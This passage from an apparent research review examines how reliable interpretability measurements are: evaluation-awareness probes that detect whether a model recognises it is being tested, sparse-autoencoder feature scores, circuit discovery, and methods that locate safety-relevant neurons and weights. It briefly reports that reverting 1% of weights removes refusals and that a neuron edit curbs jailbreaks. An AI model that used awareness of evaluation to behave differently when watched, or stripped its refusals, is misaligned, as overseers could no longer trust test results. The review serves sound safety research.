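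Researchers have treated the result as a property of the model and compared it across model sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the result rose with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such pattern across 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

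Noël tested how much the score depends on the wording of the prompts. The study paired each of six ways of framing a prompt as an evaluation with each of six ways of framing it as deployment, making 36 pairs, and used the same task text in every frame. The main analysis covered four sizes of Qwen2.5 and scored each direction on 400 texts by the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. The three pairs below share one evaluation framing, a trial that an oversight team monitors.

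| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A different model ranks first under each framing. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation with size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. Each correlation uses only four points, so pure noise would often produce both signs. But when Noël split the scoring texts into halves and recalculated every slope, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the Spearman–Brown correction. So the trend for a given pair of framings is largely repeatable, though another pair may produce the opposite trend.

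Noël concludes that wording also explains why Manek's results disagree with those of Chaudhary and colleagues, since both published correlations fall inside this range. That conclusion is less convincing, and the choice of models may be the simpler explanation. Both studies describe a contrast set of 203 entries, apparently the same one, but they tested different models. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis, and in their appendix its scores do not rise with size either.

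The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions from the same framing pair, built on different halves of the items, were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, but two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27.3% of the variance in direction was common to all the framings.

Even a repeatable direction may have little to do with evaluation. In the scoring set, the test texts are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary texts are real user requests, so a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions that Noël built from shuffled labels, which carry no information about evaluation, reached 70% to 116% of the published values. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such probes respond mostly to the structured format of benchmarks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation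 Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from a 70-billion-parameter model, where random directions had an AUROC of 0.517 and the real one 0.816. The size of the problem may therefore depend on the model or the type of control.

### Why more items cannot replace more framings

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in Noël's scores. For one framing pair and one sample of items, the generalizability coefficient $E\rho^2$ was 0.018 and the dependability coefficient $\Phi$ was 0.014. Most of the error in ranking the models came from the interaction between model and framing, whose variance was 13.4 times that of the interaction between model and item.

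If the variance between models is set to 1, the published figures imply a model-by-framing variance of about 46 and a model-by-item variance of about 3.4. With $k$ framing pairs, $n$ blocks of items and a residual variance $r$,

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{46}{k} + \dfrac{3.4}{n} + \dfrac{r}{kn}}.$$

With one framing pair and unlimited items, this gives $1/47$, or 0.021. With unlimited framing pairs and the study's four blocks of items, it gives $1/(1+0.85)$, or 0.541. Extra items barely help in the first case because they all use the same framing pair, so they don't reduce the error from that framing. Items do matter when there are many framings, because the gap between 0.541 and 1 is entirely model-by-item error.

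Noël's design probably makes items look less important than they usually are. It uses identical task text in every frame, so a direction estimated from a single item nearly matched the full version, with a cosine of 0.9925. The same test gave a cosine of 0.138 on Manek's contrast set, where the questions vary.

The paper uses its D-study to recommend about nine framings, enough to reach the conventional coefficient of 0.80. With the variance between models that the study measured, the coefficient could not exceed 0.541, however many framings were used. The figure of nine is based on the larger differences between models in the published scores. Manek's AUROCs for these four models have a spread of 0.102, compared with 0.023 for their averages over Noël's 36 framing pairs. A spread 4.4 times as wide means a variance about 20 times as large, which greatly reduces the number of framings needed.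 But Manek used a single contrast set, so the wider spread includes the interaction that extra framings are supposed to average out. Nine is therefore probably too few for these models.

Noël supports the figure with a second model family, OLMo-2, whose variance estimates give ten framings. But OLMo-2 is the most favourable case. On a common basis, its coefficient for one framing pair was 0.263, compared with 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.012 for Qwen2.5. Qwen3 would need more than 50 framings even under the Spearman–Brown formula, which is optimistic when there are several facets.

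Counting the 36 pairs as 36 separate framings is also too optimistic. The pairs combine only six framings on each side, so an error tied to one evaluation framing recurs in six pairs. For the full design, the coefficient was 0.257 when the analysis accounted for this repetition and 0.629 when it did not. The variance estimates that account for it imply that 56 evaluation framings are needed.

All the Qwen2.5 coefficients are estimated from four models, so the variance between models has only three degrees of freedom. Even if each model were measured perfectly, a variance estimated from four normally distributed values would have a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. By the formula above, about twenty framing pairs would be enough to reach 0.80 if the variance were at the top of that interval, but no number of pairs would be enough if it were at the bottom.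 The general pattern is better supported than these counts. In all three families, the model's share of the variance was small (0.8%, 3.2% and 13.1%), and the model interacted more with framings than with items.

The implementation was the largest facet, accounting for 27.5% of the variance. Noël wrote twelve versions of the scoring pipeline, each consistent with the published description. They differed in details such as which layers they counted, which tokens they dropped before averaging, whether they truncated prompts and which newline character the prompt file used. The coefficient was 0.526 with the implementation fixed and 0.041 when generalizing over implementations. At one point in the project, changing only the newline character reversed the sign of a headline result.

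### Scores for sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope each feature represents one recognisable concept, and they sometimes steer a model by strengthening or suppressing chosen features. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so a language model (the explainer) writes a short description of each from texts that activate it strongly. A second language model (the scorer) then uses the description to make predictions or ratings, and the accuracy of these is the feature's interpretability score.

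Van der Ben and colleagues tested four versions of this score:

- Simulation is the correlation between the activations that the scorer predicts from the description and the real ones.
- Detection is how well the scorer picks out texts that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing is how well the scorer judges whether marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- Purity is how consistently the texts with the highest activations express the described concept.

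They scored roughly 160 to 270 features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one condition at a time. They used four text corpora, five random draws of ten example texts from a feature's top 100, two explainers, and four wordings of the description (the original and three paraphrases). The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the reliability of a score from a single condition, for Pythia and then Apertus.

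| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording the description made little difference except to fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same corpus removed most of the agreement. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore suspect that the variation comes from the texts used for scoring rather than from the descriptions.

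The paper warns that steady averages can hide this instability. On Pythia, mean detection stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, while the ranking of individual features changed. Mean simulation scores varied more, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The two models have no features in common, so the matching pattern suggests that something about each draw moved all the scores together. Such a shift doesn't change the ranking, but the version of the intraclass correlation that the paper uses for draws counts it as error, and a large enough shift makes the estimate negative. The negative values in the table therefore exaggerate how much the ranking changed.

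The overlap between top-ranked sets does not have this defect, because a shared shift cancels out. Van der Ben and colleagues divide the Jaccard index by its chance value, so that 1 means no better than chance. Between draws, the top ten features had these values on Pythia and Apertus:

- simulation: 0.82 and 0.97
- detection: 2.09 and 0.99
- purity: 1.68 and 2.22
- fuzzing: 6.19 and 4.52

With about 240 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so a value of 2 means only about one shared feature. Fuzzing, the best of the four here, kept two or three of the ten. Rewording the descriptions left about nine of detection's top ten features in place on Pythia.

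Ties probably explain part of detection's instability. The scorer gives yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten other texts, so the score can only change in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between features is about the same size, so many features must tie, and which of them enter the top ten is arbitrary. Testing each feature on more texts would give finer scores and might make the list more stable.

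Disagreement between corpora is harder to interpret. A feature for programming syntax may rightly score well on source code and poorly on Wikipedia, and a researcher would want to know about that difference. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text, so specialisation is unlikely to explain it.

The paper mainly compares these pipeline choices with the autoencoder's architecture. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in the main text and 50% in the appendix, while the architecture accounts for less than 7% and 2%, respectively. The pipeline matters more in both sets of figures. However, the appendix's shares add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so only the intraclass correlations and overlaps show how well the scores distinguish features.

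### What carries over to components

The coefficient of 0.018 describes how well one framing pair ranks four related models. It does not apply to the components of a single model, which may differ far more from one another than those models do. But the limit on what extra items can achieve still applies. The 700 examples per harm category behind Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal edit should average out the peculiarities of individual requests, but they share one way of constructing the harmless counterpart and one set of stock refusal openings. If components respond differently to another construction, adding examples of the same kind will not reveal it.

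Steer2Edit is more directly exposed to this problem because it also derives its steering vectors from a difference of averages. A component that writes exactly along a direction from one of Noël's framing pairs would have a cosine of 0.37 with a direction from another pair, and for a less aligned component the cosine could change sign. Sun and colleagues contrast outputs that do and do not show a behaviour, which may give steadier directions than contrasting two framings. Building the vectors from several contrast sets and comparing the selected components would show whether the selection depends on the contrast set.

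Prompt wording can be a minor source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed the variance of average benchmark scores. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% and prompt wording for 2.7%. These are errors in an average rather than in a ranking, but they make it risky to assume that framings will be the main source of error in component scores. A small crossed pilot would show which condition to devote compute to.

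One of Noël's results does concern choosing among parts of a model. Manek had reported that the layer with the clearest signal is at the end of the network in smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and at the beginning in the largest (14 and 32 billion). When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the most extreme. Many layers have nearly the same score, so a tiny change can change which one ranks first. A top-k selector has the same weakness when scores near the cutoff are close.

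Sparse-autoencoder features resemble components more than whole models do, because one frozen network has thousands of them and a researcher who wants to steer the model has to pick a few. But the scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied measure how well a description predicts a feature's activations, not how much the feature affects behaviour. Those scores also use only about ten example texts per feature, while attribution scores often average over hundreds of prompts, so attribution rankings could well be steadier.

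Selecting features also involves a source of error that selecting neurons or attention heads in a fixed model does not, because retraining the autoencoder with another seed can produce a different dictionary of features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds at the sparsest setting, 56% at the next sparsest and almost none at the least sparse.

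The results of Noël and of van der Ben and colleagues show that a selection can change with the framing or the examples. Neither study involved editing a model, so the results don't show how much worse an edit becomes when the selection changes. Two top-ten lists with no features in common could still work equally well if many features have similar effects.

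## Circuits in small language models: other prompts, other estimators

Edge scores estimate an effect on the model's output, unlike the interpretability scores of features. Researchers use edge scores to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of edges, usually the top-ranked ones, that is supposed to account for one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested how much circuits change when the prompts or the scoring settings change.

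### Resampling the prompts

They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, on three tasks with clear right answers:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): finish a sentence like "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name.
- Subject–verb agreement (SVA): choose between a singular and a plural verb.
- Greater-Than: finish "The siege lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" with a number above 32.

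They also patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, for IOI and Greater-Than. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its mean. With EAP, the fast gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP generally gave smaller means and standard deviations than exact patching, but the means shrank more.

Circuits depend on averages over many prompts, so Méloux and colleagues next tested how much circuits change when the prompts change. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, found a circuit from each with EAP-IG, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They repeated this with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean index.

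| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
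| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The paper reports averages of 0.561 for resampling, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases, but they cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the SVA prompts because they are too simple to reword. On the five cases that all three tests share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so resampling looks even worse. The two values of 1.00 mean little, because GPT-2 small's SVA circuit usually has only one edge. Under resampling, none of the Llama circuits reached 0.8, the minimum that the paper tentatively suggests.

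New datasets gave steadier circuits than resamples of one dataset, which is strange because a bootstrap resample imitates the sampling error of a new dataset of the same size. Circuits from new datasets should agree no better, and slightly worse if the content also differs. Méloux and colleagues take the result to mean that circuits withstand changes of wording better than they withstand sampling noise. More likely, the two tests were not comparable. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits from resamples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with only 15% for those from new datasets.

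### Near-ties at the cut

An average over many prompts can be stable even when scores vary widely between prompts. Averaging over 100 independent prompts cuts a relative error of 1 to 0.1. An edge with a true score of 10 then has an error of about 1, so it will almost never rank below an edge with a true score of 5, but it will rank below one with a true score of 9 about 23% of the time.

The damage therefore depends on how quickly the scores fall around the cut. Suppose the edge at rank $r$ has a true score proportional to $r^{-a}$, and its average has a relative error $\varepsilon$, normal on a log scale. Two independent lists then share a fraction

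$$q = 2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{a\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

of their edges, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Their Jaccard index is $q/(2-q)$.

| Fall in score when the rank doubles | $a$ | Relative error | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 29% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 13% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

An index of 0.57, close to the paper's average under resampling, could arise in two ways. The scores may be accurate but nearly equal around the cut, or they may fall steeply there but have a relative error of 0.5, as expected from four independent prompts if the error for one is 1. An edit should be affected less in the first case, because the edges that change places have nearly equal average effects. Distinguishing the two cases would take more than the index, such as the scores just above and below the cut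 with their standard errors.

Some results do point to near-ties. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, they found 330 circuits that together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits and the fiftieth most common was in 49%, so the circuits seem to share a fairly stable core while their other edges vary. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a few borderline edges could explain why the overlaps for GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around several values.

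The circuits were also so small that replacing a single edge can change the index substantially. With the default settings, GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has 20 edges, and two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges have an index of 0.67. Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuit has seven edges, so replacing one lowers the index to 0.75 and replacing two lowers it to 0.56. A safety edit that takes the top 1% of a model's weight rows involves thousands of components, so each replacement would change the index much less, although near-ties between scores could still lower it.

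### Changing the settings

The lowest overlaps came from changing the scoring settings while keeping the prompts fixed. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, the index was 0.086 when they made two changes together, taking the median of the scores instead of their sum and replacing activations with those from the contrasting prompt instead of an average. On IOI, a method that uses gradients only at the two end points of the path gave 0.071.

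Those numbers are based on very few edges. The two Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, so their index was $3/35 = 0.086$. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could not have exceeded $10/28 = 0.36$. The two IOI circuits had nine and six edges and shared one, so their index was $1/14 = 0.071$.

The circuits still performed almost identically. On Greater-Than, the two that shared three edges differed from the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts. On IOI, five of the seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and all five had an error of 69%. In Llama-3.2-1B, even a circuit of 448 edges had an error of 59%. A handful of edges probably has so little influence on the output that almost any handful would score the same, so the similar scores may not show that quite different sets of edges work equally well.

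### Scoring edges by conductance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. Integrated gradients give every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some steps and jumps during others. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

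$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\left(a^{k+1}-a^k\right),$$

where $x^0, \dots, x^K$ are the inputs along the path, $a^k$ is the activation at input $x^k$, and $M$ is the output being explained.

Conductance and integrated gradients can rank activations differently, as in this invented example. Activation A rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 10, and from 1 to 10 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Its real effect is $10 \times 1 + 0 \times 9 = 10$, which is also its conductance. Integrated gradients multiply the total change by the average gradient, which gives $10 \times 5 = 50$. Activation B rises evenly from 0 to 10 with a constant gradient of 2, so both methods correctly give 20. Integrated gradients therefore rank A above B, although B has twice the effect.

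Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gets this kind of comparison right when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that integrated gradients can get it wrong. Real transformers also mix the branches in later layers, and the theorem doesn't cover that. The theorem is also about validity, so experiments are needed to find out whether CEAP is more reliable.

For that experiment, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found a circuit from each, giving six pairs to compare. They covered the same three tasks on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. Both methods used 200 steps along the path, so the gain did not come from finer steps. Researchers normally use far fewer steps, and CEAP's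 advantage might be different with fewer.

### When the template changes the circuit

Wu and colleagues ran that test separately for each prompt template (a fixed sentence pattern with slots for nouns or names) because different templates turned out to use different circuits. For GPT-2 small on SVA, they scored 1,000 prompts individually with CEAP and found a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

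A likely reason is that the noun that determines the verb appears in different positions. In "The [nouns] that the [noun]", it is the last word, but in "The [noun] from the [nouns]", it comes earlier, so attention heads have to carry its number forward past a misleading noun. If the two groups follow this division, it makes sense that the model would use different edges for them.

In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between component and template, and more prompts from the same templates cannot average it out. The ranking then depends on the mix of templates. For example, if one edge scores 10 on the first group and 0 on the second, and another scores 3 on both, the first edge ranks higher when the groups are equally common, with an average of 5. It ranks lower when the first group supplies only a tenth of the prompts, with an average of 1. Both averages can be perfectly reliable,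 but they describe different mixes of prompts, and the right one for an edit depends on the prompts that the edited model will receive.

Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a task's complete circuit or predict how an edit will behave on an unseen template, because a task can take endless forms. In one of their examples, they took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it in another prompt to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular verb instead. They also checked whether sparse models, whose training forces most weights to zero, use one circuit for all templates. Circuit overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks.

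The evidence doesn't fully support this pessimism. An unlimited number of templates may still use a limited number of circuits, and the SVA templates formed only two groups. If new templates usually fall into existing groups, a varied enough sample could cover them. The harder problem is that the sample may miss a rare group, and a high overlap between resamples would not show this.

### Using one variant's circuit on another

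Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits found on one version of a task work on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as word order or the number of names. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it recovered, where 1 means all of it, and compared the transferred circuit's score with that of the circuit found on the target variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit scored lower by more than test-set noise could explain.

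| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

These overlaps should be read against a baseline in Rai and colleagues' appendix, where circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's data had an index of 0.58 and random sets had 0.026. Most of the disagreement between variants therefore also appears within a single variant. Halving the data makes scores noisier, so the ceiling for circuits found from all 600 prompts is probably a little higher than 0.58. Overlap also poorly predicted whether a circuit would work elsewhere, since pairs that transferred both ways had practically the same median overlap as pairs that transferred only one way.

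Some of the variation is clearly real. In the entity-binding task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks what is in one box. Rai and colleagues made eight variants that differ only in the position of the right answer in the list. On Qwen2.5, the circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily to 0.41 for the first and last positions. Sampling noise would not follow the order of the list. On last-position prompts, the first position's circuit recovered only 0.27 of the behaviour, while the last position's circuit recovered 0.93.

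The count of failed transfers is less convincing as evidence of different mechanisms. The noise allowance covers only the choice of test prompts, but a circuit found from another 600 prompts could have scored differently. The paper's tables suggest this matters. On IOI prompts with an extra filler sentence, the GPT-2 small circuit found on that variant recovered 0.56 of the behaviour, while a circuit found on prompts that name the subject first recovered 0.89. A circuit that is weak on its own variant may also fail on other variants for the same reason, which would look like one-way transfer.

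Pooling the variants hides the problem but doesn't necessarily harm the result. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. It recovered 0.92 of the behaviour on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as much as each task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one and 55% only in the entity-binding one. So a selection method can find two mechanisms at once if the prompts represent both well. In a similar mixture on GPT-2 small, the pooled circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score when 30% of the prompts were IOI. A kind of harmful request that makes up 2% of a safety dataset might have much less influence on the selection.

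Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, scores the edges for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and then averages within each cluster to find its circuit. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants, and in four of these pairs each variant was clearly covered by different circuits. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to detect only the largest differences.

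### Scores that the method has to learn

Some newer methods learn their scores by training, which makes the seed for that training another source of error, even when the model itself is fixed. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts every component's score at zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, largely keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components, and blends the others towards their values on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original behaviour. Varying $k$ produces one ranking that should work at any circuit size.

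Arora and colleagues trained the scores with three seeds on 12 combinations of task and model. Their performance measure averages, over a range of circuit sizes, how much behaviour the top-ranked components recover, and it can exceed 1. The overall mean was 2.03, with a standard deviation of only 0.038 between seeds, but one case varied much more. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the mean was 2.50 and the standard deviation was 0.426. One seed scored 2.99, so the other two must both have scored about 2.25.

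More training might help. With ten times as many steps, the validation score on ARC-Challenge rose from 2.96 to 3.61, which suggests that the ranking had not settled in the standard run. The seed comparison also measures only performance, so two seeds could score equally well with different components at the top. Arora and colleagues found that rankings from weaker gradient methods differed from theirs mainly on MLP blocks and much less on attention heads. The choice of estimator may therefore affect the selection of MLP components more than the selection of heads.

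They also applied the method to weight rows to find which changes from instruction tuning make a model refuse. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights to their pre-tuning values removed most refusals, while GSM8K accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%.

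## Safety parameters, neurons and heads: other datasets, other seeds

Refusing harmful requests is a much broader behaviour than choosing a verb form, and several methods claim to find the part of a model responsible for it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four of these methods find the same part when the harmful prompts change. They call this property "convergent identifiability", and it amounts to reliability over datasets. (The paper uses "reliability" for whether changing the selected part changes the model's safety, which is closer to validity.)

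### Four methods and ten datasets

The methods select parts of very different sizes:

- SNIP and Wanda, two scores that Li and colleagues count as one method, select individual weights. SNIP estimates how much the loss would change without a weight, and Wanda how much the output would change. The selector takes the top 1% to 9% in each weight matrix.
- SafeNeuron selects rows or columns of weight matrices. For each harmful prompt, it finds the 1,000 or 2,000 in each matrix whose removal most changes the model's internal representation, and it keeps those that recur across the prompts.
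- NLSR selects entries of LoRA matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. NLSR trains such matrices to make the model safer and keeps the largest 20% of their entries.
- SafeLayer selects a block of consecutive middle layers.

For the first three methods, Li and colleagues used ten datasets of 128, 200 or 2,000 harmful prompts, depending on the method. One came from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from a public collection, PKU-SafeRLHF. They ran the method on each dataset and divided the number of components in all ten selections by the number in at least one:

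$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}.$$

| Score or method | Ten-way IoU | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.39 and 0.45, but 0.01 on Mistral | 0.08 and 0.09, but 0.001 on Mistral |

Apart from NLSR on Mistral, the overlaps ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. Li and colleagues compare them with an ideal of 1, which is too strict because any finite sample of prompts introduces some error. Comparing them with chance is too lenient, since ten random top-1% lists would have an expected overlap of about $10^{-19}$, and even an overlap of 0.01 would be far above that.

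Wanda's overlaps are probably higher than SNIP's because the weights in its score are the same for every dataset, and the typical input sizes may not vary much between batches of text. SNIP depends on the gradient of the loss, which should vary more. Both methods score individual weights, so component size can't explain the difference.

NLSR's result on Mistral is harder to explain. A change of data source is not the cause, because all ten datasets came from the same collection. Differences in how training runs represent an update also don't explain why NLSR did much worse on Mistral than on two other models. In all three, two runs can learn nearly the same update with different matrix entries, because many pairs of LoRA matrices have the same product.

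There is no overlap figure for SafeLayer, which chooses layers in two stages. The first stage compares the model's activations on harmful and ordinary prompts, and it found similar middle layers with all ten datasets. The second stage scales a growing block of layers and counts refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. The block should end where scaling has the greatest effect. Li and colleagues tried three sets of prompts on Llama-2 and found peaks in this effect at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. They also failed to reproduce the original refusal count for the unmodified Llama-2. The original scoring code was not available, so the failure may come partly from counting refusals differently.

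### What removing utility components does

A model may need some of the selected components for harmless prompts too. To isolate the components specific to safety, Li and colleagues also ran each method on ordinary instructions and removed the components it selected there from each of the ten safety selections. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the top 1% for safety and the top 2% for ordinary instructions, this reduced the overlap among the safety selections from 0.29 to 0.18.

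Removing components at random would leave the overlap about the same. The fall therefore means that the utility run was more likely to select the components that the ten safety runs agreed on. Suppose the ten selections contain 100 different weights, of which 29 are in all ten. If the utility run removes $x$ of these 29 and $y$ of the other 71, then

$$\frac{29-x}{100-x-y} = 0.18.$$

The smallest possible $x$ is 13.4, when $y$ is zero. So at least 46% of the weights common to all ten safety selections were also among the top 2% for ordinary instructions. The same calculation for SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16, gives at least 88%, so SafeNeuron also selects most of the neurons it reliably selects for harmful prompts when the prompts are harmless.

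These neurons may still have something to do with safety. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one version of each of three models for safety and another for helpfulness. They found that both kinds of training mainly affected the same neurons, around 15,000 of them. Replacing these neurons' activations in the safety-trained model with those from the helpfulness-trained model made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe. The reverse replacement made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. Both results held for all three models.

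Subtracting a utility selection could therefore discard neurons that strongly affect refusal. Whether to subtract it depends on the edit. Deleting neurons that ordinary answers also need is likely to do damage, so the overlap after subtraction is more relevant to edits that delete neurons. Edits that retrain neurons may need to include the shared ones, in which case the higher overlap before subtraction seems the fairer measure.

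### Studies that found stable neurons

Chen and colleagues also tested whether random variation in training changes which neurons matter for safety. They compared a model after ordinary instruction tuning with the same model after further safety training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Each MLP neuron's change score is the root-mean-square difference between its activations in the two versions,

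$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{DPO}}(t) - a_i^{\text{tuned}}(t)\right)^2},$$

over about 40,000 tokens $t$ from answers to 200 prompts. They selected the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, which is 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model. When they repeated both stages of training with five seeds, the selections had an overlap and a Spearman correlation above 95%.

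The selected neurons also had similar effects across all five runs. Copying their activations from the safety-trained model into the instruction-tuned one restored over 90% of its safety performance. As a control, copying activations for the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. Neurons ranked below the top 20,000 had much less effect than those at the top.

A more recent method, *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), selects neurons for a weight edit. It records each MLP neuron's highest activation on every prompt, then trains a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that separates harmful prompts from benign ones using a weighted sum of the activations. It selects the neurons whose positive probe weights are more than three standard deviations above the layer's mean, clusters them by similar activations, and trains one shared weight update per cluster.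 Across ten text models, the edit cut the average success rate of jailbreak prompts from 44.5% to 1.1%.

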